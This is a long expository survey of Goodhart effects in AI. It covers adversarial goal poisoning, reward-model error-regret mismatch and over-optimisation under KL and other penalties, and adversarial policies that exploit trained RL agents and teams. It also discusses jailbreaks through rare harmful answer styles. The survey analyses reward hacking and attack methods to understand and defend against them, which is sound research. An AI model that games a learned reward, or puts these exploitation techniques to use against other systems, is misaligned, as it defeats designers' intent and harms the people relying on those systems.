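In *adversarial goal poisoning*, the victim wants a quantity x to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim can't observe x, only a measurement X that is right on average but noisy. The amount of noise depends on something else, y, which the opponent can see and the victim cannot:

X ~ normal(x, σ²(y)).

The opponent looks for options with low x and a lot of noise, and the victim picks whichever option has the highest X.

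Say the victim has one option worth 10, which it measures exactly, and ten options worth 0, which it measures with normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a worthless option would need an error of ten standard deviations to win, and the victim almost never makes a mistake. If the standard deviation is 10, an error of one standard deviation is enough. Each worthless option then has a 15.9% chance of measuring above 10, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

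1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The victim picks a worthless option about 82% of the time, and the average value of its choice falls from 10 to about 1.8. With twenty such options, it would pick a worthless one about 97% of the time.

The opponent can cause harm by supplying noisy options, without falsifying anything, because the victim always chooses the option with the highest measured value. Every measurement in the example is unbiased, so an auditor who averaged the errors over many options would find nothing wrong.

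The harm from this kind of selection depends on how often very large errors occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, optimising a measure harder first becomes useless and then harmful. In goal poisoning, the adversary can influence how common large errors are. Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has mostly not dealt with this influence yet. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers only settings without an adversary and leaves adversarial ones to later work.

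### Optimisation theft

Manheim's other model, *adversarial optimization theft*, is harder to picture. The victim's measure is its goal plus an irrelevant quirk X, and the opponent, having seen this, selects states by its own goal multiplied by the same quirk:

victim's measure = victim's goal + X

opponent's measure = opponent's goal × X.

Suppose an airline's AI agent chooses hotels for stranded passengers from a booking site's list. The agent's score for a hotel reflects its quality, but a quirk also raises the score if the hotel has flattering photographs. Half the hotels pay the site commission. Half of those that pay have flattering photographs, as do half of those that don't. The site quietly removes the hotels that have flattering photographs but pay no commission, and those that pay commission but lack flattering photographs.

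Exactly half the remaining hotels pay commission, the same as before, so the list looks fair. But every hotel on it with good photographs now pays, and those are the ones the agent tends to choose. If the agent chose at random from the shortened list, or by photographs from the full one, the site would still earn commission only half the time. Because neither selection helps the site by itself, Manheim calls the opponent's measure "purely parasitic". The model is adapted from one that he and Garrabrant named after Campbell's law. Donald Campbell, a social scientist, observed that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

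### Are these failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that these failures are, at least in some senses, unavoidable. Every model simplifies what it represents, and a learned model is likely to be least accurate where it had the least data. Complex systems with several uncoordinated agents therefore always contain the conditions for these failures. Yet he also concludes that the failures are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". The two claims are consistent if errors are unavoidable but particular exploits of them can be prevented. This reading makes his first claim believable, but much weaker than it first sounds.

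One of his supporting arguments does not work. He infers from a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that any attempt to control a system more complex than one's model will be imperfect. But the theorem covers only regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". A regulator that isn't a model of its system may still succeed completely and just be more complicated than necessary. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

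Even if every model contains errors, many of them are harmless. A metro map shows nearly every distance wrong, but passengers can still use it to find the right train. An adversary needs an error that changes what the victim does, and the gain must exceed the resources needed to bring about the situation where the error occurs. The argument from simplification does not establish that a given system has such errors, or how many resources an adversary would need to reach them.

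A victim can avoid goal poisoning if it can tell how noisy each measurement is. *Embedded Agency* recommends a Bayes estimate, which pulls a noisy measurement towards a typical value. Suppose the victim in the numerical example expects options to be worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 5. It should then multiply any measurement whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 by 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. A worthless option now has to measure above 50 to beat the good one, and with ten worthless options the chance of a mistake is about 3 in a million. Manheim's victim can't make this correction because it doesn't see y. *Embedded Agency* also doubts that the correction would work against proposals that someone has optimised to look good to the victim's particular expectations.

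Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) considers a scoring formula, such as one for credit, whose subjects can inflate their data at a known cost. If each unit of some characteristic adds 2 points to a person's score, and inflating it by an amount a costs 2a², the best choice is a = 0.5, which raises the score by 1 point. Everyone does the same, so the statistician can subtract 1 point from every score, and the scores are as accurate as if no one had cheated. People still have to inflate their data to avoid falling behind, and each bears a cost of 0.5 for no advantage. Hardt and colleagues reach a similar result for accept-or-reject decisions. For costs like the price of books, they give an efficient method that comes as close as one likes to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

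More capable optimisers may still change the answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising its designers' objective will cause a catastrophe unless they supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also proves that with any amount of information, however small, some objective improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. These results concern a single agent, not an outside attacker, but here too failure depends on how hard something is optimising as well as on the objective being incomplete.

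Another reply to Manheim is that most of these failures are familiar. Economists have studied *principal-agent problems* for decades, in which one party relies on another whose interests differ and whose conduct it can't fully observe. Adversarial optimisation looks like a special case of these, spoofing and co-option look like ordinary computer security problems, and coordination failures resemble a large prisoner's dilemma. Only accidental steering is hard to classify. This reply fits the cobra breeders well, since the authorities set the reward and could withdraw it. It fits a fraudster less well, because the airline never hired the fraudster, can't set the terms, and may not know that the fraudster exists.

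If the reply is right, it also weakens the claim that the failures are unavoidable, because economics offers principals ways to limit their losses. But those methods generally require the principal to know what the other party can do and at what cost. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician knows the cost of inflating each characteristic, and Hardt and colleagues' Jury knows the Contestant's cost function. Designers who have located a gap can at least try to estimate what an adversary would gain by steering the system into it and what the steering would cost. They can't estimate either for a gap they only expect, so they can't tell whether the steering cost is high enough to deter anyone.

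## How large a loss can a small error in a reward model permit?

A reward model whose average error is close to zero can still lead a system to behave as badly as it possibly could. Suppose a system has only two actions, and its designers train a reward model on a record of past choices:

| Action | Share of the data | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

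The average error is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. A system trained to maximise the score will always choose B, since 1.1 is higher than 1, and will get a true value of 0 instead of 1. The past choices averaged a true value of 0.999, so the designers would have done far better not to train the system.

The loss depends on the error's location and direction as well as its size. If the reward model scored B at −1.1, its average error would still be 0.0011, but the system would choose A and lose nothing. An average error below 0.001 could do no harm in this example, because B can outscore A only if the errors on the two actions add up to at least 1. Errors that large raise the average by at least 0.001, even if they fall entirely on B, which has the least weight in the average.

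### The error-regret mismatch

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high loss an *error-regret mismatch*. *Regret* is the true value a system loses by not following the best available policy. They scale it from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, so a system that always chooses B has a regret of 1.

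In this setting, designers train a reward model on some distribution of states and actions until its average error is at most ε. A system then finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. For a given ε and regret limit L, the data distribution is *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L, and unsafe if even one leads to a regret of L or more.

The paper also shows that if the data gives some probability to every action in every state, a small enough ε always makes the data safe. But ε has to shrink with the smallest probability in the data, which is why the threshold in the two-action example was 0.001. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, nearly all of them extremely unlikely, so ε would have to be tiny. Lukas Fluri acknowledges in a summary of the paper that training a reward model to the required accuracy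 might take too long to be feasible.

The negative result applies to levels of accuracy that designers can reach. For any fixed ε, the data is unsafe if some policy has high regret and uses states and actions that the data hardly covers. A reward model can then greatly overrate that policy's actions while being accurate everywhere else. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its designers train the reward model to penalise harmful answers, but people can write a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain almost no such answers, so giving them a high score would barely affect the average error.

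Collecting data on cat emojis would not solve the problem if there are enough other harmful styles. Suppose there are 1,000 non-overlapping harmful styles. However the designers divide their data, at least one style gets no more than a thousandth of it, so an error of 1.1 on that style adds at most 0.0011 to the average error. Fluri and colleagues prove in general that when enough bad policies use entirely separate actions, no data distribution is safe. They also give a set of linear inequalities that determines exactly which data distributions are safe when nothing restrains the system's optimisation. But calculating these inequalities requires the true reward, and designers who could compute that wouldn't need a reward model.

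These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could pass the accuracy test, but not how likely training is to produce one. In the two-action example, a record of 100,000 choices would include about 100 cases of B, which is probably enough for any sensible method to learn that B is worthless. The argument is much stronger for a style with no examples, where the score depends entirely on how the network generalises. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mismatch.

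A small error can also do great harm where data is plentiful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that waits in a common state, passes through a step that costs it 1, reaches a goal worth a large reward, and goes back to waiting. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 moves, this cycle earns 19 points every 102 moves, or about 0.19 per move. Suppose the reward model scores the costly step at +1, because people who want the goal also approve of steps towards it. The agent can then score 1 per move by staying on that step forever, compared with about 0.21 for repeating the cycle. Its true reward would be −1 per move, the lowest possible, although the reward model was wrong about only one state, by 2 points on a scale from −1 to 20. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, since people would still approve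 of the step for the same reason.

### A penalty for drifting from a reference policy

Designers rarely let a system maximise a learned score without restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model against a reward model, they start from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The system maximises

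average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the new one often does things that the reference policy hardly ever did.

If the past choices in the two-action example are the reference policy, always choosing B multiplies its probability by 1,000, so the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, while the score rises by only 0.1. With β at 0.1, the penalty keeps B rare, and the best policy under it chooses B about 0.3% of the time. Lowering β to 0.01 raises that to 96%.

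A larger error can overcome a stronger penalty. If the reward model scored B at 2.1, the system would choose B 98% of the time even with β at 0.1, although the average error would still be only 0.0021. The system chooses B more often than not once B's advantage in score exceeds about β × log(1/p), where p is B's probability under the reference policy. With β at 0.1 and p at 1 in 1,000, that advantage is 0.69. If B were a thousand times rarer, the advantage would only have to double, to 1.38, while the average error needed to produce it would fall from 0.0017 to 0.0000024. Designers would therefore find the error much harder to notice when the bad action is rarer, even though the action would be only slightly harder for the system to exploit.

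This is roughly why Fluri and colleagues find that the KL penalty does not remove the mismatch. They prove a version of the negative result for RLHF with a KL penalty and a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons. The data is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

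### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty fails more completely if very large errors are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as their size grows, from *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly. Stock market returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, with the chance of a score above t equal to 1/t³. The reference policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy that does so once in a hundred answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 at a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead scores above 100,000 once in ten thousand answers, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0024. Raising the score threshold further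 and lowering the frequency in proportion can make the divergence arbitrarily small. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), both new policies would have a divergence of about 10.

If those extreme scores are errors, the true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high score but almost no divergence from the reference policy and no more true value. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a little misleading because the theorem describes training that achieves nothing, and that need not be a disaster. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

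By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true value as high as one likes. This may not hold if the errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, scores are noisy for answers of middling value and exact for all others, so selecting the highest scores mostly selects middling answers.

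To test whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13, for a gain in score of less than 0.03.

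Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately gave a small reward model heavy tails by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserved the ranking of answers but made the extreme scores enormous. They then trained a language model on these scores and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. They were far more stable under a penalty based on the *Rényi divergence*, which increases much more when an action's probability is multiplied many times over. In the numerical example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the policy that aims above 1,000 and 16.1 for the one that aims above 100,000, so a policy can no longer make the penalty disappear by aiming higher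 and less often.

### Comparing states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL in the penalty with the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (new probability / reference probability − 1) under the new policy. For a system that always chooses B, this is 999, compared with 6.9 for KL. They also apply the penalty to both the states that a policy visits and the actions it takes in them.

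Their simulation of insulin treatment shows why comparing states matters. The true reward is the patient's health, but the objective puts the cost of insulin first. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step looks almost the same if one compares only actions. But over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, which a comparison of states detects.

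For a score whose correlation with the true reward is r under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)),

with both gains in standard deviations. If the system can make the right-hand side positive, it has improved on the reference policy, even though nobody can observe the true reward. The theorem requires r to be positive, which rules out the two-action example. There the score goes up exactly when the true value goes down, so r is −1, and a check of the correlation would have exposed a fault that the average error concealed.

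With as few as three possible answers, a score can pass a correlation check and still favor the worst answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that gives two common answers 49% of the time each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare answer 2% of the time, with an acceptability of 0.4. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it correlates with acceptability overall, but it rates the rare answer highest.

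Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulations and in RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Their median results, with the best setting of each penalty, include these:

| True reward | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
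| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The new penalty recovered most of the possible gain for insulin but little of it for pandemic policy, where it kept the system safe mainly by keeping it close to a mediocre reference. The advantage in RLHF was small. When a chatbot gives one answer and stops, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared could help. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalising states to have a different effect from penalising actions for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, such as the airline's agent.

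The theorem covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference policy sometimes reaches. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the system against the worst true reward compatible with the measured correlation, and report better worst-case results than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They describe an adversary choosing that reward, but this adversary is a hypothetical reward function and cannot change the situations the system meets.

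### How much over-optimisation have researchers measured?

The theorems cover what could happen, but in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happened in experiments, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against these smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

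It rose and then fell. One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β (not the penalty strength above) depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning a similar curve fitted, with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline.

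At any given distance from the original model, policies trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, rather than language. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, the true reward fell as the system was further optimised for an inaccurate one. They explain this geometrically. The behaviours possible in such a world form a solid with flat faces, and the two rewards are directions in that space. If these directions are less than a right angle apart, raising the inaccurate reward at first also raises the true one. When the system reaches a face, it has to turn and move along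 it, and the new direction can lower the true reward.

Later work found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits language models trained directly on people's preferences. The pattern can also occur when only the prompt changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the automated judge rated more highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

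Where the errors fall matters as much in these studies as in the two-action example. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that ranks the best few per cent of answers backwards with one that does so for the worst few per cent. Errors among the best answers may look harmless at first, but the system's win rate collapses as the system moves further from the reference policy. Training is still effective when the reward model ranks only the best answers correctly.

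Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now have an answer. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

This relationship closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that the optimisation budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, because a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one leaves some of the information in the data unused. Making optimisation safer by adding data therefore takes a lot of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the budget and yields about 40% more gain.

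These measurements also suggest that heavy tails are not the main cause of over-optimisation so far. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, but the open reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, so the features that earn an answer an undeserved high score also tend to make the answer worse.

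### Do these results apply to an outside adversary?

In all this work, the system's own training moves it towards the reward model's errors. The penalties were not designed to stop an outsider who supplies inputs to a finished system. A KL penalty compares two policies' responses to the same input and doesn't affect which inputs the system receives.

Aouad and colleagues and Wahi both define the usual penalty as an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, which makes it especially weak here. Suppose forged promises of a refund appear in one of the airline's conversations in 5,000. If training increases the policy's divergence on those conversations by 50, an enormous change, the average rises by only 0.01. The penalty therefore hardly constrains how the agent responds to forgeries, and a fraudster can send nothing else. Zhang and colleagues state their limit for each input separately,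 which avoids this problem. But even that limit allows the trained policy to honour forged promises if the reference policy already did.

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues has a similar limit. Their theorem compares two policies in the same environment, but an adversary changes the environment, which can change how often a policy visits each state. Designers would therefore have to measure the correlation and the divergence again with the adversary present. The evidence on tails has the same limit, since Zhang and colleagues say only that open reward models tend to look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for.

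Fluri and colleagues' positive result carries over in simple cases. Suppose the average error is at most ε and every combination of input and answer makes up at least a share m of the data. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer can then lose at most ε/m on any input in the data's range, no matter who chose the input. But for ε/m to be small, the reward model must be accurate even about the rarest combination, and, as before, no designer can check that for a system that accepts free text.

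The negative result only partly applies to adversaries. An adversary can make bad inputs common, as training made action B common in the two-action example. But ordinary training finds a high-scoring error without extra effort, whereas an adversary has to discover the bad inputs and make the effort to steer the system to them each time.

Fluri suggests that the mismatch may help explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training) and why they are so hard to eliminate. This is plausible if the trained chatbot will still give a harmful answer in some rare style, because a user can then ask for that style. But the theorems do not show that such a style remains after training, or that a user could find it. They do give designers good reason to expect gaps in any reward model that scores a very large range of answers, even if the designers have found none.

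## How do trained opponents drive a system into its weak states?

An attacker who suspects that a system has gaps, but doesn't know where they are, can train another program to find them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. The attacker lets the program practise against the system many times and rewards it when the system fails. The result is an *adversarial policy*, which can beat that system by acting in the environment they share but may be useless against any other.

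### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method, which has three steps:

1. Freeze the victim, so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Treat the victim as part of the environment.
3. Train an opponent in that environment by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for the victim's failure.

Two programs that learn at the same time are hard to analyse, because each keeps changing in response to the other. Freezing the victim leaves only one learner. Suppose the next state of the world depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v, through a rule T(s, a, v). The attacker then faces the simpler rule

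T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's policy in state s.

A victim that has stopped training responds to the attacker's actions in a regular way, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like friction or gravity. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network and learns how the victim behaves by playing against it. Developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, in case retraining introduces new faults, but this also gives an attacker a fixed target. Gleave and colleagues therefore consider a frozen victim realistic.

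Earlier attacks changed the victim's inputs directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes small disturbances to the screen images that Atari-playing programs rely on. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Fan, Wei and colleagues simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Without interference, one standard driving policy completed the turn every time. It completed 99% of turns when the attacker could shift each of its readings by up to 0.01, but only 6.5% when the limit was 0.05.

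An attacker who wants to alter a car's readings has to get between its sensors and its policy. Other drivers and pedestrians can't do that, so they can change what the car's camera sees only by moving in front of it. An adversarial policy has the same limits, so it has to reach the victim's weak states through moves that the environment allows.

### The simulated-robot contests

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to attack AI players that other researchers had trained and published for two-player contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In others, a kicker faces a goalkeeper, or two sumo wrestlers try to stay on their feet. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which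 took about 8 hours on four processor cores.

An ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of contests. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, less often than ordinary opponents did.

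To test whether the adversarial blocker was simply good at blocking in an odd way, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a constant false reading of its opponent's position, so that it could not see what the opponent was doing.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | about 1% |

Blinding the runner made it much worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, without physically getting in its way.

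Strange behaviour alone was usually not enough to beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won 30% to 50% of the penalty contests but less than 1% of the others. Yet the trained adversary was only slightly more unusual than the random opponent, judging by the activity inside the victims' networks. A designer who tested the runner against opponents that moved at random would have found almost nothing wrong with it, because only a small part of the unfamiliar states defeat it and random behaviour rarely reaches them.

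The fault was in the victims' policies, which had learned to win only in the situations that training had covered. Their objective was accurate, since they were supposed to win and were rewarded for winning.

### Why practice against copies leaves gaps

*Self-play* means training a system on games against copies of itself. It produces plenty of data on the situations those copies create and very little on others. A blocker that lies down early in training probably gains nothing, because the runner at that stage just runs past. Training then makes the blocker less likely to lie down, so later runners rarely face a blocker that does.

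This would matter less if every game were *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. A system that beat all its past versions would then beat every opponent they could beat. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. If the first version of a program always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never improves. According to *ApproxED* (2023), earlier methods of finding a stable solution to a game usually cycle like this or diverge.

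The runner that can see does better than the blind one against an ordinary blocker but worse against the adversary, so neither is better against every opponent. The robot contests are therefore not transitive, even though professionals reliably beat amateurs in human football and wrestling. Gleave and colleagues urge caution with self-play and other methods that assume transitivity.

A designer would like a measure of weakness that doesn't depend on which opponent happens to turn up. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy beyond what it would gain against perfect play. Say a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1. Perfect play chooses each option a third of the time, and nobody can gain anything against it on average. Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply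 is always to play paper, which earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round.

The player's exploitability is 0.25. For someone who always plays rock, it is 1.

Most other opponents would fail to exploit this weakness. Against the player who favours rock, an opponent who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per round, and one who always plays rock breaks even. A perfect player also breaks even, because choosing each option a third of the time earns the same against everyone. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) addresses the same problem in the board game Connect4. A solver can play the game perfectly, but matching a learned strategy against it does not show how exploitable the strategy is. The researchers had to build a separate opponent that used the solver's scores to exploit the strategy's mistakes.

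### What a trained opponent can measure

Finding the best possible opponent means working out the best reply at every point in the game. This is intractable in large games because it requires searching every possible line of play, and even Connect4 has about 4 trillion positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an approximate best opponent using a mixture of search and reinforcement learning. In small games, where they could also compute the exact answer, their estimates converged to it. In large games, the trained opponent learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games by self-play.

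A trained opponent can't gain more than the best possible opponent would, so the trained opponent's gain is a *lower bound* on exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who had tried only rock and scissors would estimate the player's exploitability as 0, when it is 0.25. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker trained badly.

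*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers, each with a different learning method, and reports the largest gain any of them achieved. The other two reached at least 94% of that gain in every environment. This agreement makes it less likely that the paper greatly underestimates what an attacker could gain, though all three could still have missed the same weakness.

These lower bounds can be very high. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies from three training methods and trained an exploiter against each until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiters won between 90% and 96% of the time. One of the methods was league training, which exposes a system to a varied pool of opponents and so should fill some of the gaps that self-play leaves. Exploiters still beat it 94% of the time, about as often as they beat agents that had learned independently.

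### A better reward for the attacker

An attacker rewarded only for winning gets no feedback until the contest ends, and that feedback doesn't show why the victim lost. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write more detailed rewards. In each round it proposed four reward formulas, and the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each one. They then used GPT-4o again to pick the best formula from the training records, and the next round started from that formula. The search needed four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o. The formula for sumo rewarded staying upright, controlling the ring and destabilising the opponent, and it shifted from stability to aggression as the attacker's win rate rose.

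They then looked for *critical states*, the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. They trained a selector to choose a limited number of moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most damage. In the penalty contest, the victim failed 48% of the time when left alone, 51% when the random actions came at random moments, and 83% when they came at the selected moments. The attacker then trained further, with an extra reward in critical states when small changes in what the victim saw produced large changes in what it did.

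The table gives the attackers' success rates. The second column is for a fixed reward from earlier work that also counts the victim's losses.

| Contest | Reward for winning only | Fixed reward | GPT-4o's reward | GPT-4o's reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Runner and blocker | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty kick | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Motorway merge | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
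| Motorway exit | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Motorway cut-in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

Success rates from different papers are not comparable. Gleave and colleagues' method, which rewards the attacker only for winning, achieved 51% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, while Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in the same contest. Jiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the victim's actions, but their search for critical states seems to require altering them. An attacker would probably have to run the search on a private copy of the victim.

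### Attackers who never confront the victim

An attacker may be unable to enter the victim's contest. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training bystanders to attack instead. Some of the experiments use the strategy game StarCraft II, where the victims fight computer-controlled units and the attacker's units belong to neither side. Others use a driving simulator, where the attacker's cars are part of the surrounding traffic.

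The bystanders can't see the victims' reward, so Peng and colleagues reward the bystanders when the victims are damaged or their task is delayed, which are both signs of failure. The bystanders also see only part of the map, so a second network estimates how much each step contributed to the final result. It learns by making its estimates for a whole episode add up to that result.

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. On a simulated motorway it fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection from 72% to 28%. In both driving tests, the attacker controlled three of the five vehicles around the victims, so it may have merely blocked the road rather than found a weakness. Peng and colleagues also trained bystanders with a conventional reward. On the motorway, these lowered the win rate by only about 25 percentage points, compared with 90 for the new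 reward, so the vehicles' presence alone was evidently not enough. At the intersection, the conventional reward lowered it by 30 points and the new one by 45, so simple obstruction may explain more of that result. An outside observer could mistake either attack for what Manheim calls accidental steering, in which traffic causes trouble that nobody intended.

### Attacks on cooperating teams

An attacker can exploit the way members of a team react to each other. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first overrides the actions of one StarCraft unit. Its teammates respond by moving to guard or heal it. Over the next three steps, the attack overrides the units whose plans changed most in response, to keep them from helping. Averaged over six maps, this cut the team's win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. Random interference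 reduced it only to 78.6%, and an earlier attack that targeted single units reduced it to 69.6%.

An attacker who can override a unit's actions already controls part of the team, which is far more access than an opponent has. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only slightly distort what some team members observe. The attacker looks for the actions by those members that would most endanger the team even if the others responded as helpfully as possible, then distorts the observations to induce those actions. This increased safety violations more than earlier attacks did, but the team still performed its task about as well as before, so an operator who monitored only task performance would notice little.

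Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added danger. The limit is proportional to the size of the distortion and to the square of the number of compromised members, but the actual harm may grow more slowly.

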